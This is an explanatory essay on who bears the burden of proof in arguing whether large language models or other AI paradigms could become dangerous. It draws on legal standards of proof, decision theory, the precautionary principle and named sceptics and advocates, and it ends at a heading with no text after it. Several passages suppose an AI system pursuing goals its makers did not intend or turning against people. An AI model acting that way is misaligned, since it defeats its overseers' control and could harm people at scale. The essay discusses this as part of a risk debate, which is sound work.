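# Burden of proof and unequal error costs in judging whether an AI paradigm can become dangerous

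## The two ways to be wrong about a kind of AI

In debates about artificial intelligence, the burden of proof is the question of who has to make their case before anyone acts. Researchers have built AI in several different ways since the 1950s. The main one today is the large language model, a program that learns from enormous amounts of text by predicting what comes next. Some experts think these systems could cause harm on a very large scale, while others think the method will stop improving well before that point. Experiments cannot fully settle this, because the disagreement is partly about systems that nobody has built yet, so people argue about who should have to prove what. Some want the danger demonstrated before governments and companies pay for precautions, and some want the builders to demonstrate safety before they go further. Others would compare how bad each possible mistake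 would be and decide on that basis.

### Paradigms, ceilings and danger

A paradigm is a general way of building AI. One example is symbolic AI, in which programmers write facts and if-then rules by hand and the computer combines them. Another is training large neural networks on text. A paradigm covers more than any single product, since a company can retire one model and build the next in the same way with more computing power and better data. People disagree about how much a method can change before it counts as a new paradigm.

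A ceiling claim is a claim that a paradigm cannot pass some level of ability, however far people develop it. An example is "No language model will ever plan reliably, whatever its size." This claim covers systems nobody has seen, so anyone who makes it needs to explain why further development will not remove the obstacle. "Today's language models make mistakes in long calculations" is not a ceiling claim, because it describes only current systems.

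A paradigm is dangerous if systems built in it could cause serious, large-scale harm, either because someone uses them for that purpose or because they act in ways their makers did not intend. A system can be dangerous in this sense without human-level ability across the board. A chess program that beats every human player threatens no one, but a system that cannot drive a car or manage a household budget would be dangerous if it could find and exploit flaws in hospital software faster than the hospitals could repair them. So would a system whose only outstanding skill is guiding a novice through altering a virus. The people who misuse such systems can supply much of what they lack, such as motive, money and physical labor.

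A claim that a kind of AI has a capability ceiling is therefore reassuring only if the ceiling is below the level at which serious harm becomes possible. Language models might never match a good scientist and could still be dangerous. It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and infer danger when a model passes a test that a critic said it would fail. The result shows that the critic was wrong about the model's ability, but it is little evidence that the model is dangerous.

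Some people who make ceiling claims still favour preparing before any danger is present, through research, testing, safeguards, laws and emergency plans. A ceiling claim becomes a dismissal when someone holds it confidently and offers it as a reason not to prepare.

### Four outcomes

Suppose, to keep things simple, that a society either prepares or does not, and that the paradigm either becomes dangerous or does not.

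| | The paradigm becomes dangerous | The paradigm never becomes dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| **Society prepares** | Safeguards exist when the harm threatens, though they may still fail | **False alarm:** society spends money and gives up useful products for nothing |
| **Society does not prepare** | **Missed danger:** the harm arrives and people have to improvise | Nobody pays for precautions and nobody needed them |

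Reducing one kind of error tends to increase the other. A more sensitive smoke alarm catches more fires, but it also goes off more often for burnt toast. *Prove it! The Burden of Proof Game in Science vs. Pseudoscience Disputes* (Pigliucci and Boudry, 2013) uses smoke alarms as an example of errors that are not equally serious, since a missed fire does far more harm than a needless alarm. Criminal courts lean the other way because they treat convicting an innocent person as the worse mistake.

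The table simplifies preparation, which comes in degrees, from a few research grants to an outright ban. A false alarm that leads only to grants is a much smaller loss than one that leads to a ban. If safeguards work well enough that nothing happens, people may later mistake the episode for a false alarm. Even when the alarm was false, preparing may have been reasonable, just as it is reasonable to buy fire insurance for a house that never burns.

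### Burden, standard, presumption and prior

People in this debate use four terms almost interchangeably, although the terms mean different things. *Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation* (Walton and Macagno, 2010) discusses an everyday example from the American legal scholar John Henry Wigmore that is enough to distinguish them. A owns some property and wants M to invest in it. B wants M to keep the money. M will invest only if persuaded that the property is profitable.

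If M stays in doubt, M does nothing and B wins, even if B has said nothing. The burden of proof is therefore on A. This burden, which Wigmore called "the risk of nonpersuasion", determines which side loses if the evidence does not settle the matter. The standard of proof is how strong A's evidence must be. M might risk a small sum on a friend's tip but want audited accounts before risking a pension. The presumption is what M takes as true until someone shows otherwise, here that the investment is not worth making. The prior probability is how likely M thought it was, before hearing from A or B, that a property like this would pay.

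Presumptions and priors are the easiest of these to confuse. A prior is an estimate, while a presumption is a rule about what to do until someone makes a case for doing otherwise. M may believe that most such properties are profitable and still keep the money in the bank until A makes a case.

Courts have long distinguished the burden of proof from the standard of proof. In 1967 a New York judge found that a 12-year-old boy had stolen $112 from a woman's pocketbook. State law required only a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that the theft was more likely than not, and the judge acknowledged that the proof might not meet the criminal standard of "beyond a reasonable doubt". The boy faced up to six years in a training school. The US Supreme Court reversed the decision in *In re Winship* (1970), with Justice Brennan writing for the majority that the boy was entitled to the criminal standard.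 The ruling changed only the standard of proof; the evidence and the side that bore the burden stayed the same. Justice Harlan, agreeing, wrote that fact-finders will sometimes be wrong, and that a higher standard reduces wrongful convictions but increases wrongful acquittals, so the choice of standard should reflect how bad each mistake is.

The burden of proof decides a case when there is too little evidence to settle it. *Some Questions of Proof and Probability* (Leggatt, 2023), a lecture by a judge of the UK Supreme Court, describes the case of the "Popi M", a ship that sank in the Mediterranean in near perfect weather. The owners blamed a collision with a submarine, and the insurers blamed worn-out plating. The trial judge thought a submarine collision very improbable but the insurers' theory even less likely, so he accepted the owners' explanation. The House of Lords, then Britain's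 highest court, overruled him, holding that he was free to find that the owners had not proved their case and should have done so.

Leggatt uses such cases to draw a partly original distinction between the standard of proof, which concerns how probable a claim is on the evidence, and the burden of proof, which concerns whether there is enough evidence to judge by. He asks his audience to imagine that a blue bus runs someone down in a town where one company operates 80% of the blue buses. The bus was probably that company's, but he thinks the figure alone is too little evidence to find the company liable, since it includes nothing about routes or timetables. Much of the evidence about what a paradigm will be able to do in ten years is limited in the same way, which is one reason the burden matters so much in arguments about AI.

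Courts also have to predict danger, and some standards of proof may be impossible for such predictions to meet. In *Addington v. Texas* (1979), a mother had petitioned to have her son, Frank Addington, committed to a mental hospital indefinitely. He conceded that he was ill but denied that he was probably dangerous, and his lawyers wanted the criminal standard, proof beyond a reasonable doubt. The US Supreme Court chose an intermediate standard, "clear and convincing" evidence, partly because it doubted that a state could ever prove beyond a reasonable doubt that a person was both mentally ill and likely to be dangerous. The Court was deciding about a man's liberty, so its standard shouldn't simply be copied over to software. But its concern applies to predictions in general, because whoever bears the burden of proof will always lose if nobody can meet the standard.

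### How the argument stalls

Someone asked the philosopher Richard Heck how to tell which side of an argument has the burden of proof. Heck (2013) answered, "The other guy has the burden of proof," and added that the answer was serious and the situation really was that bad.

In arguments about AI, one person often says that the idea of a language model causing a catastrophe is extraordinary, and that whoever believes it should prove it. The other replies that companies are releasing a powerful technology they do not fully understand, and that they should prove it safe. Each person puts the burden of proof on the other, so each can claim to have won if the other offers no proof.

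Pigliucci and Boudry separate an evidential burden of proof from a prudential one. The evidential burden falls on whoever holds the less plausible view given what is already known, such as people who say that aliens are visiting the Earth. The prudential burden arises when one mistake would do more harm than the other. Someone who picks up a gun and wonders whether it is loaded should assume that it is, even if it probably isn't. The person who finds an AI catastrophe far-fetched is invoking the evidential burden, and the person who wants proof of safety is invoking the prudential one. Neither gives way because each is appealing to a real principle, and they could both be right because they are answering different questions. Pigliucci and Boudry add that high stakes do not excuse anyone from asking how plausible the harm is; a precautionary rule that ignores plausibility can paralyse policy.

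Putting the burden of proof on whoever makes the positive claim, as some people do, doesn't break the deadlock, because almost any claim can be stated positively or negatively. "Language models can become dangerous" and "language models have a ceiling" both sound positive. Pigliucci and Boudry would instead look to the consensus of the relevant experts. That works well for claims about alien visitors, but poorly here, because the relevant experts are among those disagreeing.

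It also matters whether anyone has to decide. Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford argue in *The Burden of Proof and Its Role in Argumentation* (2007) that the law aims at practical decisions, while people in a discussion often want only to raise or lower each other's degree of belief, which may not need to cross any particular threshold. In the House of Lords' *In re B (Children)* (2008), Lord Hoffmann described the law as a binary system "in which the only values are 0 and 1", with the burden of proof resolving any doubt that remains. Two researchers can argue about whether language models could become dangerous and finish with probabilities of 30% and 60%. A government drawing up a budget is closer to the court's position, because putting off the decision leaves it unprepared. But unlike a court, it has no rule agreed in advance about which side loses if doubt remains.

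### How probable it is, and whether to act on it

Richard Jeffrey, a philosopher of probability, used skating to illustrate the gap between believing and acting. Someone thinks the ice on a lake is four times as likely to hold as to break. If an afternoon's skating is as good as a soaking is bad, the sum is 4 × 1 − 1 × 1 = 3, which is above zero, so the skater should try the ice. If the water is deep and very cold, so that falling in is ten times as bad as skating is good, the sum becomes 4 × 1 − 1 × 10 = −6, and the skater should stay on the bank, even though neither the ice nor the skater's opinion of it has changed.

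A short exchange in the 1950s addressed whether scientists should do calculations of this kind. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that they cannot avoid it. Scientists have to accept or reject hypotheses as part of their job, but no evidence ever verifies a hypothesis completely. They therefore have to decide when the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how serious a mistake would be. In Rudner's examples from factory inspection, people want much more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. He also wondered what probability the Manhattan Project scientists had required for the hypothesis that the first atomic explosion would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever asked themselves the question in that form.

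Three years later, in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, Jeffrey (1956) accepted most of this reasoning but used it to argue that scientists should stop accepting hypotheses. If acceptance depends on how serious an error would be, a scientist can't accept a hypothesis on everyone's behalf, because people rely on the same hypothesis for many decisions, and an error would be more serious in some than in others. For example, the evidence that a batch of polio vaccine is free of live virus might be good enough for a vet who wants to inoculate a pet monkey but not for a doctor who wants to inoculate a child. A scientist who accepts the claim fails the doctor, and one who rejects it fails the vet. Applying the strictest standard to everyone doesn't help, because it is too strict for the less risky uses. Jeffrey proposed that scientists report a probability and let the doctor and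 the vet each decide.

Rudner had anticipated this. He wrote that anyone who reports a probability *p* has already accepted the hypothesis that the probability is *p*, so the question of how much evidence is enough arises again. Jeffrey replied that scientists should not accept that hypothesis or any other. He counted Rudner's objection among the strongest against his own view, and admitted that the view looks little like science as people practise it, since physics textbooks list Maxwell's equations as laws with no probability attached.

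Jeffrey's argument is stronger than Rudner's when scientists can state a probability and their audience knows how to use it. Those conditions often don't hold for scientists who advise governments. Steele (2012) argues in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* that Rudner's conclusion applies to these advisers because they have deep-seated practical reasons for making value judgments.

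Suppose a well-known researcher tells a newspaper that large language models are a dead end. By Rudner's account, in accepting this hypothesis she has judged the evidence sufficient. But how much evidence is sufficient depends on who relies on her claim. A doctoral student who believes her and picks another topic will lose a few years if she is wrong. A health ministry that believes her and cancels its plans for an AI-assisted outbreak could lose far more. If she is 80% sure, the student can reasonably act on her word, but the ministry has to consider the other 20% and the action threshold, which is the probability of danger above which preparing is better on average than not preparing. Neither can tell from "dead end" whether she is 80% sure or 99.9% sure.

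Jeffrey would advise a researcher to state a probability for the claim that matters to the decision. She might be 90% confident that language models will never reason like a good scientist without ever having estimated the probability that they could help someone build a weapon, and the ministry needs the second estimate. If she cannot honestly give one, she can at least say which decision she had in mind when she called the evidence good enough. This would follow Rudner, who wanted scientists to be precise about the value judgments in their work.

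## The view that danger must be shown first

Many sceptics of AI danger would put the burden of proof on the people who predict it. Sceptics can hold this view without claiming that the paradigm has a ceiling, and some of its best-known defenders compare AI to electricity. They think the people predicting catastrophe are the ones asking for something, usually money or restrictions, and have not yet justified it.

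### Extraordinary claims

The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, sets out the evidential argument in detail. The hypothesis is that AI systems able to improve themselves would quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. Thorstad calls a claim extraordinary if its prior probability is low, and holds that such a claim needs strong evidence before it deserves much credence. It isn't enough to show that such rapid growth is physically possible, or that a few considerations suggest it.

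He thinks the prior is low because the hypothesis requires very rapid growth. In one model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a system's intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18. But rapid growth often levels off. The world's population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and in a famous model from 1960 it reaches infinity in 2026, but it is now a little over 8 billion.

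Thorstad also argues that good ideas become harder to find as a field uses up the easy ones. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than forty approved drugs, and by the 2000s it led to less than one. Chipmakers doubled the capacity of their hardware every two years between 1971 and 2014, but this took enormous increases in labor and capital because their research productivity fell eighteenfold. He expects the same decline in AI research, along with bottlenecks and physical limits. He says that these problems put a burden on the hypothesis's advocates, and that the best-known philosophical defences, by Bostrom and David Chalmers, have not met it. He does not say that the problems make the hypothesis impossible.

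Another philosopher, Dan Williams, describes a more general "default scepticism" in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026). On this view, crazy things rarely happen, so people should start out doubting anyone who predicts the largest and fastest transformation in history within a few years. Williams is broadly sympathetic to what he calls responsible AI scepticism, which accepts that AI is improving rapidly and does not dismiss today's systems as fancy autocomplete or claim that the method will soon stop yielding progress.

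How improbable the prediction looks depends partly on the comparison. Someone who compares AI research with drug research will expect progress to slow, while someone who compares it with the world economy, which by some estimates has grown at an accelerating rate over thousands of years, may find further acceleration less strange. Williams also cites newer evidence than Thorstad had, a November 2026 assessment by the research organisation METR. It found that models from the AI company Anthropic had been improving on benchmarks at nearly twice their earlier rate since October 2025, probably mostly because of AI itself. A year of faster progress falls well short of the sustained growth that Thorstad wants evidence for, and his warning about population applies to it too, but it is relevant to his prediction that the research would get harder.

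Thorstad also sets a heavy burden of proof because the claim he examines is so strong. He points out that someone who predicts the end of humanity has to show more than that AI could cause financial disasters or misfire weapons. By the same reasoning, someone who predicts only a financial disaster, or an epidemic started with an AI system's help, has less to show, and neither harm requires a machine far more intelligent than people.

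Williams concedes that he knows of no conclusive argument for scepticism. Sceptics therefore have to allow that the people they find crazy might be right, and he thinks this "should weigh heavily on collective decision making". He adds that the strongest sceptical arguments dispute only how fast and how far AI will go, not the direction. A low prior may be a good reason to put the probability of catastrophe at 5% instead of 50%, but a government that accepts 5% still has to consider how bad the catastrophe would be, just as Jeffrey's skater has to consider how deep the water is.

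### Reasons a government can explain

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, object to using such a figure at all. They argue that the state in a liberal democracy should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. People can ignore the published odds for a horse race, so nobody has to explain them. But if a government stops a company from releasing a model because of a 10% risk of extinction, it has to be able to explain the 10%, and Narayanan and Kapoor think it can't.

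They consider three ways of arriving at such a number. The first is to use past cases, as insurers do with the accidents of similar drivers, but there are no past cases of AI causing human extinction or anything much like it. The second is to work from theory. Astronomers can extrapolate from the thousands of small asteroid impacts they have seen to the frequency of large ones, and can estimate how large an impact would cause a global catastrophe. Nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress and politics.

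That leaves personal judgment, which varies widely. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a months-long tournament in which AI experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions, tried to persuade each other, but few changed their minds. The median AI expert put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, compared with 0.38% for the median superforecaster. Among the AI experts, a quarter said 12% or more and another quarter said 0.25% or less.

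Narayanan and Kapoor argue that track records can't settle whom to believe, because exaggerating very small risks hardly affects a forecaster's score. Suppose one forecaster always gives the true probability, and another does the same except that she never goes below 1%. She will say 1% for a one-in-a-million event, which is ten thousand times too high. But if the true probabilities are spread evenly, the two forecasts differ for only one event in a hundred, and when such an event doesn't happen, her score is barely worse. Under a common scoring rule, the gap between them averages less than a ten-thousandth of a point per forecast, while luck moves a single score by about 0.3.

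Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that two forecasters would each have to make around a hundred million forecasts before the better one had a 95% chance of coming out ahead. This assumes the forecasters predict different events. If both predict the same events, most of the luck cancels out, and a similar calculation gives roughly a hundred thousand forecasts, which is still far more than anyone makes on questions like these.

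They explicitly make the burden of proof one-sided. They list reasons why forecasters might overestimate the risk, such as that people who worry about AI are more likely to take up forecasting it, and they set aside the reasons for underestimating it. They argue that high estimates need defending because people are using them to argue for restricting freedom. They would want low estimates examined just as closely if someone used those to argue for restrictions.

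This is a good argument against basing a law on a number that nobody can explain, but a weaker one about which policy is safer. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, which is a forecast about the same unprecedented event. They think that if anyone's estimates deserve weight, the superforecasters' do, not the AI experts'. Yet in the same tournament, as Williams notes, the superforecasters gave only a 2.3% chance that an AI system would reach a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and one did so that July. This mistake about ability does not show that they were wrong about extinction, but it is a reason to trust them less about AI. Molly Hickman, who worked for the forecasting platform Metaculus, replied more generally in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024) that probabilities for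 unique events can be useful for policy.

Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *Science and speculation*, offers a more sympathetic reply. Cotra is very worried about AI, but she defends the demand for established evidence. She compares science to a court that excludes rumours even when they are informative. This standard makes science slow, but it lets people with very different priors agree. She thinks relaxing it for policy in general would be more likely to produce vaccine bans than good AI regulation. Her objection is that science may be too slow in this case. Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much carbon dioxide emissions would warm the planet, and scientists took about eighty more years to reach a consensus.

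Studies of AI can go out of date while people are still debating them. A randomised trial by METR suggested that AI tools from early 2025 made experienced programmers slightly slower. When METR tried to repeat the trial with tools from late 2025, programmers dropped out or switched tasks to avoid the risk of having to work without AI. Cotra concludes that norms she otherwise supports have "a serious chance of getting us killed", although she still hopes that scientists can agree in time.

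Narayanan and Kapoor's standard also raises the difficulty that troubled the Supreme Court in *Addington*. If no past cases, theory or track record could justify an estimate of extinction risk, the people who bear the burden of proof will lose no matter how dangerous AI is. Narayanan and Kapoor say this could change in theory, but they "aren't holding" their breath.

### Safety before there is a design

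Engineers have their own reason for waiting, which is that making a machine safe requires knowing how it can fail, and that depends on how it works. Nobody yet knows how a machine much smarter than people would work, so attempts to make one safe are guesswork. In May 2024 a researcher leaving OpenAI wrote that people need to learn how to control such machines. Slashdot's *AI Threats 'Complete BS' Says Meta Senior Research* reports that Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, replied that people first needed "the beginning of a hint of a design" for something cleverer than a house cat. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist then at the Chinese technology company Baidu, made a similar point in 2015 when he compared worrying about evil robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

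LeCun gives the fuller argument in remarks collected in *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI safety*. He expects engineers to make AI safe the way they did with cars and airliners, by building them, finding out what goes wrong and improving them. He thinks mistakes along the way may hurt some people but will not wipe out humanity. Until there is a "semi credible design", he says, debating the danger is like discussing the sex of angels. Thorstad adds that even good safety work can be wasted. Techniques developed for expert systems, which follow rules written by people, might be almost useless for today's neural networks, and techniques for neural networks might be just as useless for whatever replaces them.

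The philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi recently argued that nobody can say exactly what a machine would have to do to build one smarter than us, because anyone who knew would have built it already. She concluded that there is no rational basis for concern. In *Against radical skepticism about future technologies*, Olle Häggström (2026) objects that this argument would apply to any technology that does not exist yet. If it were sound, economists could not forecast growth, which depends largely on new technology, and Albert Einstein would have had no good reason to sign his letter warning President Roosevelt about nuclear weapons in August 1939, when nobody had built one.

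Häggström's objection defeats the general rule that there is nothing to worry about until a design exists, but it doesn't show that every imagined technology deserves attention. By August 1939 physicists had split uranium atoms and had good reason to think a chain reaction was possible, so Einstein had much more evidence for his concern than someone worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Whether a technology deserves attention depends on how much people know about ways to build it, and they can know a good deal before they have a design.

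LeCun's more modest argument relies on trial and error, so it depends on the early errors being survivable. Häggström agrees that trial and error has generally served people well, because when an inventor died in a crash, others could learn from it. But he thinks a superintelligent AI with the wrong goals might leave nobody to learn. LeCun thinks getting the design slightly wrong could not be that bad. If LeCun is right, waiting for a design does little harm, but the absence of a design is not evidence that he is right.

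The argument is also weaker for a paradigm that already exists. Engineers have a design for large language models and can study how it fails. LeCun does not think these models will lead to human-level AI, so he does not count them as the missing design. But he thinks safety should be part of a design from the start. In a 2025 talk quoted in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he called for systems that are "safe by design" and contrasted them with language models, whose makers rely on fine-tuning, or further training, for safety.

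### Attention to present harms

Some critics object more to what people neglect while discussing future danger than to the evidence for it. Thorstad would rather see work on bias, opaque systems and disruption to jobs. In *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, an episode of the podcast Into AI Safety, he discussed how arguments about the singularity had diverted hundreds of millions of dollars from interventions known to work, and he urged people to concentrate on problems such as poverty, disease and the rise of authoritarianism. The essay *Red teaming existential risk from AI* similarly describes the focus on extinction as a distraction from harms that people can already observe. M. F. Robbins (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse is Extremely Boring Now*, describes the end of the world as an obsession of elites and says most people "have bigger problems".

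This argument is strongest for philanthropy, since a donor cannot give the same dollar to a malaria charity and an AI research group. It is weaker for laws, because a parliament can regulate both deepfakes and dangerous models, and a rule requiring companies to report accidents would help with both. Thorstad also suggests that if the danger is far off, later generations could deal with it better, because they will know more, have more money and perhaps face less extreme poverty. That is a reasonable case for postponement if there is a lot of time, so it also depends on a forecast.

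*The Basic Argument for AI Safety* notes that it is often unclear whether philosophers who dismiss AI risk believe that it is negligible, or that people should ignore it even though it is not. Anyone who dismisses the risk because other harms are already here has to say which they believe. If the risk is negligible, money spent on it is wasted regardless of those other harms, and the argument again depends on evidence about the risk. If it is not negligible, someone would have to compare it with the other harms, because the fact that they are already here does not make them larger or easier to reduce.

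### Resilience in place of restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to act. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, they start from the fact that experts disagree about the future of AI and probably will continue to. Some measures would help if one view is right and do harm if the other is. Allowing only a few licensed companies to build powerful models might help contain a superintelligence. But if AI is a more ordinary technology, it would concentrate power in those companies, and a flaw in one widely used model would expose everyone who relied on it. Releasing models openly has the opposite advantages and drawbacks, so a compromise might satisfy nobody.

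Narayanan and Kapoor don't think a cost-benefit calculation helps in choosing policies, because they distrust the probabilities and think nobody knows whether some policies would help or harm. They prefer policies that people with very different values can accept and that stay useful, or at least harmless, if the assumptions behind them are wrong. They call catastrophic misalignment, in which a system disastrously pursues goals its makers did not intend, a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could help determine whether it is. Astronomers were in this position in early 2025, when they gave an asteroid about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032 and then ruled out an impact with further measurements. So they want governments to pay for research on AI risks and to monitor how people actually use and misuse AI.

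Their main policy is improving resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. Much of this is safety preparation, such as early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, technical expertise in government, and help for defenders who want to use AI against hackers. They expect these measures to be worthwhile however AI turns out. They are more cautious about promoting competition and open models, because they accept that these could make a superintelligence harder to control. They recommend going ahead for now, while preparing to change course if AI develops differently than they expect.

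The journalist Derek Thompson accepted much of Kapoor and Narayanan's account of AI's economic effects but not their view of its risks. He argued that AI has dangerous abilities that even its developers do not foresee, and that this justifies extraordinary measures, including limits on what companies may release. In their reply, *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan say that a measure is more extraordinary, and needs a stronger justification, if it responds to harm that has not happened yet, restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. The standard of proof is therefore low for paying a hospital to fix its software and much higher for banning open models by emergency decree.

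They also doubt that restrictions would work for long. Governments can limit the spread of nuclear weapons partly because enriched uranium is hard to get, and AI has no equivalent bottleneck. By their estimate, models that anyone can download are only months behind the best. They would rather block the later steps of an attack, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA, which helps whether or not the attacker used AI.

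In the same essay, they concede that limiting access to advanced models might help in the short run, and that testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare. They also admit that governments have invested little in resilience, and that the US government is poor at the patient, coordinated work it requires. This matters for the comparison because a government could reject restrictions in favour of resilience, fail to fund it, and end up with neither.

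### What changed by November 2026

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan announced a new research organisation, STABL, and set out the views behind it. The largest change from Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 paper, *AI as Normal Technology*, concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. In 2025 they allowed that this might be possible, but they expected AI's role in research to grow gradually and thought that the pace of technical progress had no direct bearing on AI's effects on society. All three now expect abilities to keep improving quickly, and the first question on their research agenda is how to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement, because they want early warning of what it might do.

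Their first results suggest that AI agents cannot yet do open-ended research, since expert reviewers firmly rejected the agents' papers. This is compatible with METR's finding that AI is speeding up progress at Anthropic, because an AI system that writes and tests code well can save researchers a lot of time even if it cannot choose a good question or write a good paper.

They have kept most of the policy. They still expect the speed of society's transformation to depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on what AI can do. They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they do not want to rely on limiting who has them or on training them to behave well. Resilience is still the defence they most want to strengthen.

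The new tests make one part of the burden easier to meet. In 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor saw little prospect of evidence that could justify an estimate of extinction risk. They now plan to repeat their research tests regularly with better models. If expert reviewers began accepting the agents' papers, that would be evidence of the rapid progress Narayanan and Kapoor have doubted, though not in itself evidence of danger.

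## The view that safety must be shown first

Supporters of precaution argue that waiting for proof of danger has allowed preventable harm before. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives the example of asbestos, a risk that regulators often disregarded because nobody had proved that it caused lung disease. By the time scientists established the link, it was too late to prevent much of the harm. In 1991, when the evidence on climate change was weaker than it is today, Vanuatu's ambassador to the United Nations, Robert van Lierop, said that small island states could not wait for conclusive proof. "The proof, we fear, will kill us," he told other negotiators. The legal scholars Druzin, Boute and Ramsden quote him in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) because they think the same could be true of AI.

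This way of thinking is usually called the precautionary principle, which is a family of rules that allow or require protection against serious harm before anyone has proved that the harm will occur. Only some of these rules would require AI developers to prove that their systems are safe.

### From Rio to Wingspread

The mildest version of this view is that uncertainty doesn't justify delaying precautions. The Rio Declaration, adopted at the UN's 1992 conference on the environment, says that where there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage", "lack of full scientific certainty ..." for putting off cost-effective measures. This rules out only one argument for waiting. Turner and Hartzell (2004) point out in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* that people who take no precautions still comply, as long as they don't give scientific uncertainty as their reason.

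Other versions permit precaution without requiring it. The international lawyer James Crawford wrote that governments can read the principle as justifying regulation of a risk before the evidence is clear. Druzin and colleagues describe how this reading helps governments defend themselves in trade disputes. In a 2001 case about asbestos, the appeals body of the World Trade Organization held that a government may rely in good faith on a "divergent, but qualified and respected, opinion" and need not follow the majority of scientists.

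The version of the precautionary principle that moves the burden of proof comes from a 1998 meeting of about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists at Wingspread, in Wisconsin. They called for precautions against threats to health or the environment "even if some cause and effect relationships are not fully established scientifically", and put the burden of proof on "the proponent of an activity, rather than the public". Their version applies to any harm, however small or reversible, unlike the wording in the Rio Declaration. It doesn't specify how strong the proof has to be.

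Suppose studies conflict about whether the next generation of language models could help an amateur make a dangerous virus. Under the Rio wording, a government could not use the conflict as a reason to postpone affordable safety tests. Under Crawford's reading, it could either restrict the models based on the more worrying studies or leave them alone. Under the Wingspread wording, the companies would have to show that their models were safe, and they would fail to meet that burden if the studies kept conflicting.

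Druzin and colleagues argue that precaution is already a general principle of international law and that states therefore have a duty to regulate AI. They would prefer a version of the principle that puts the burden of proof on developers, but they concede that it does not yet have enough international support. In a 2010 ruling on a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over pulp mills, the International Court of Justice accepted that a precautionary approach might be relevant but declined to reverse the burden of proof.

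### Who holds the evidence

One of the best arguments for reversing the burden of proof comes from an earlier case before the same court. In 1995, as France resumed nuclear tests in the Pacific, New Zealand asked the court to reopen a 1970s case about French testing. The court refused, and Judge Christopher Weeramantry dissented. He reasoned that when one party threatens another with irreversible damage, the party making the threat may hold most of the information about it, so it is logical to ask that party for the proof.

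Druzin and colleagues apply this to AI developers. A company knows what data it used, what its internal tests found and which safeguards failed, while an outside scientist may see only the finished product. If the outsider must find evidence of danger and fails to, the company can release the model, even if the outsider had little time and no access to its inner workings. The legal scholar Jonathan Wiener adds that proponents are also best able to produce new evidence. According to Sunstein's *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Wiener supports shifting the burden for this reason but warns that it could lead to too much regulation.

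The argument works better for a particular model than for a paradigm. A company can disclose how its current model behaves, but it has no private information about what language models will be able to do in ten years. It may not understand its current model very well either, because engineers design how a neural network learns, not what it ends up doing. Druzin and colleagues want governments to withhold approval until developers fully understand the possible harms. That requires much more than disclosing what developers already know, since some of the information may not exist.

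Unequal information also supports a milder requirement. Sunstein describes a version of the principle under which people who expose others to a possible risk must disclose what they know about it. Disclosure would correct much of the imbalance that concerned Weeramantry, but it would not settle which side loses if the evidence remains unclear after everyone has seen it.

### Strong evidence before "no worry"

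In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, asks for evidence from people who dismiss the danger. He observes that companies are racing to build AI that first matches and then surpasses human experts at almost any mental task. Nobody knows how to make sure that such a system would do what its developers intend, and if it turned against people, the loss could be total. So he thinks people should have "very strong evidence before concluding there is nothing to worry about". He finds that most of the arguments he has heard fall far short of this, and that many are only the intuitions of people who feel certain.

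Some of those arguments are ceiling claims. Bengio answers the claim that AI systems "just predict the next word" by saying that it describes how a system works, when the important question is what the system can do. He also thinks a system could become dangerous without every human ability. If it matched the best AI researchers, a company could run hundreds of thousands of copies at once and improve its AI much faster. On timing, he points out that before ChatGPT most researchers, himself included, thought its abilities were decades away. He allows that progress could still stall.

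Critics compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because the possible punishment for unbelief is infinite. If the possible loss is infinite, even a tiny probability seems to justify any precaution. Bengio answers that the probability is not tiny. In a December 2023 survey, the median AI researcher put the chance of extinction-level harm at 5%. He adds that nobody has to treat the loss as infinite, since many harms that advanced AI might cause would be finite and still unacceptable.

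Bengio agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that such figures cannot settle policy on their own, but he gives them some weight as the considered intuitions of experts, much as people do with economists' long-term forecasts. His reply to the Pascal comparison holds even with a much lower estimate. The median superforecaster put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, or about one in 260, and people routinely insure themselves against less likely events.

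Bengio's argument supports putting a burden of proof on anyone who says that society can ignore the danger. Putting one on developers requires a further argument, because a government could reject the claim that the danger can be ignored, pay for safety research and still let companies continue their work. He also claims that decision theory leads to the precautionary principle, although philosophers often present the principle as an alternative to the standard theory, in which people weigh outcomes by their probabilities. His own reasoning is often closer to the standard theory. For example, he says that it may be worth finding a cure for cancer a bit later to avoid a risk of everyone dying. This argument compares losses and needs no special rule about proof.

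### A ban until scientists agree

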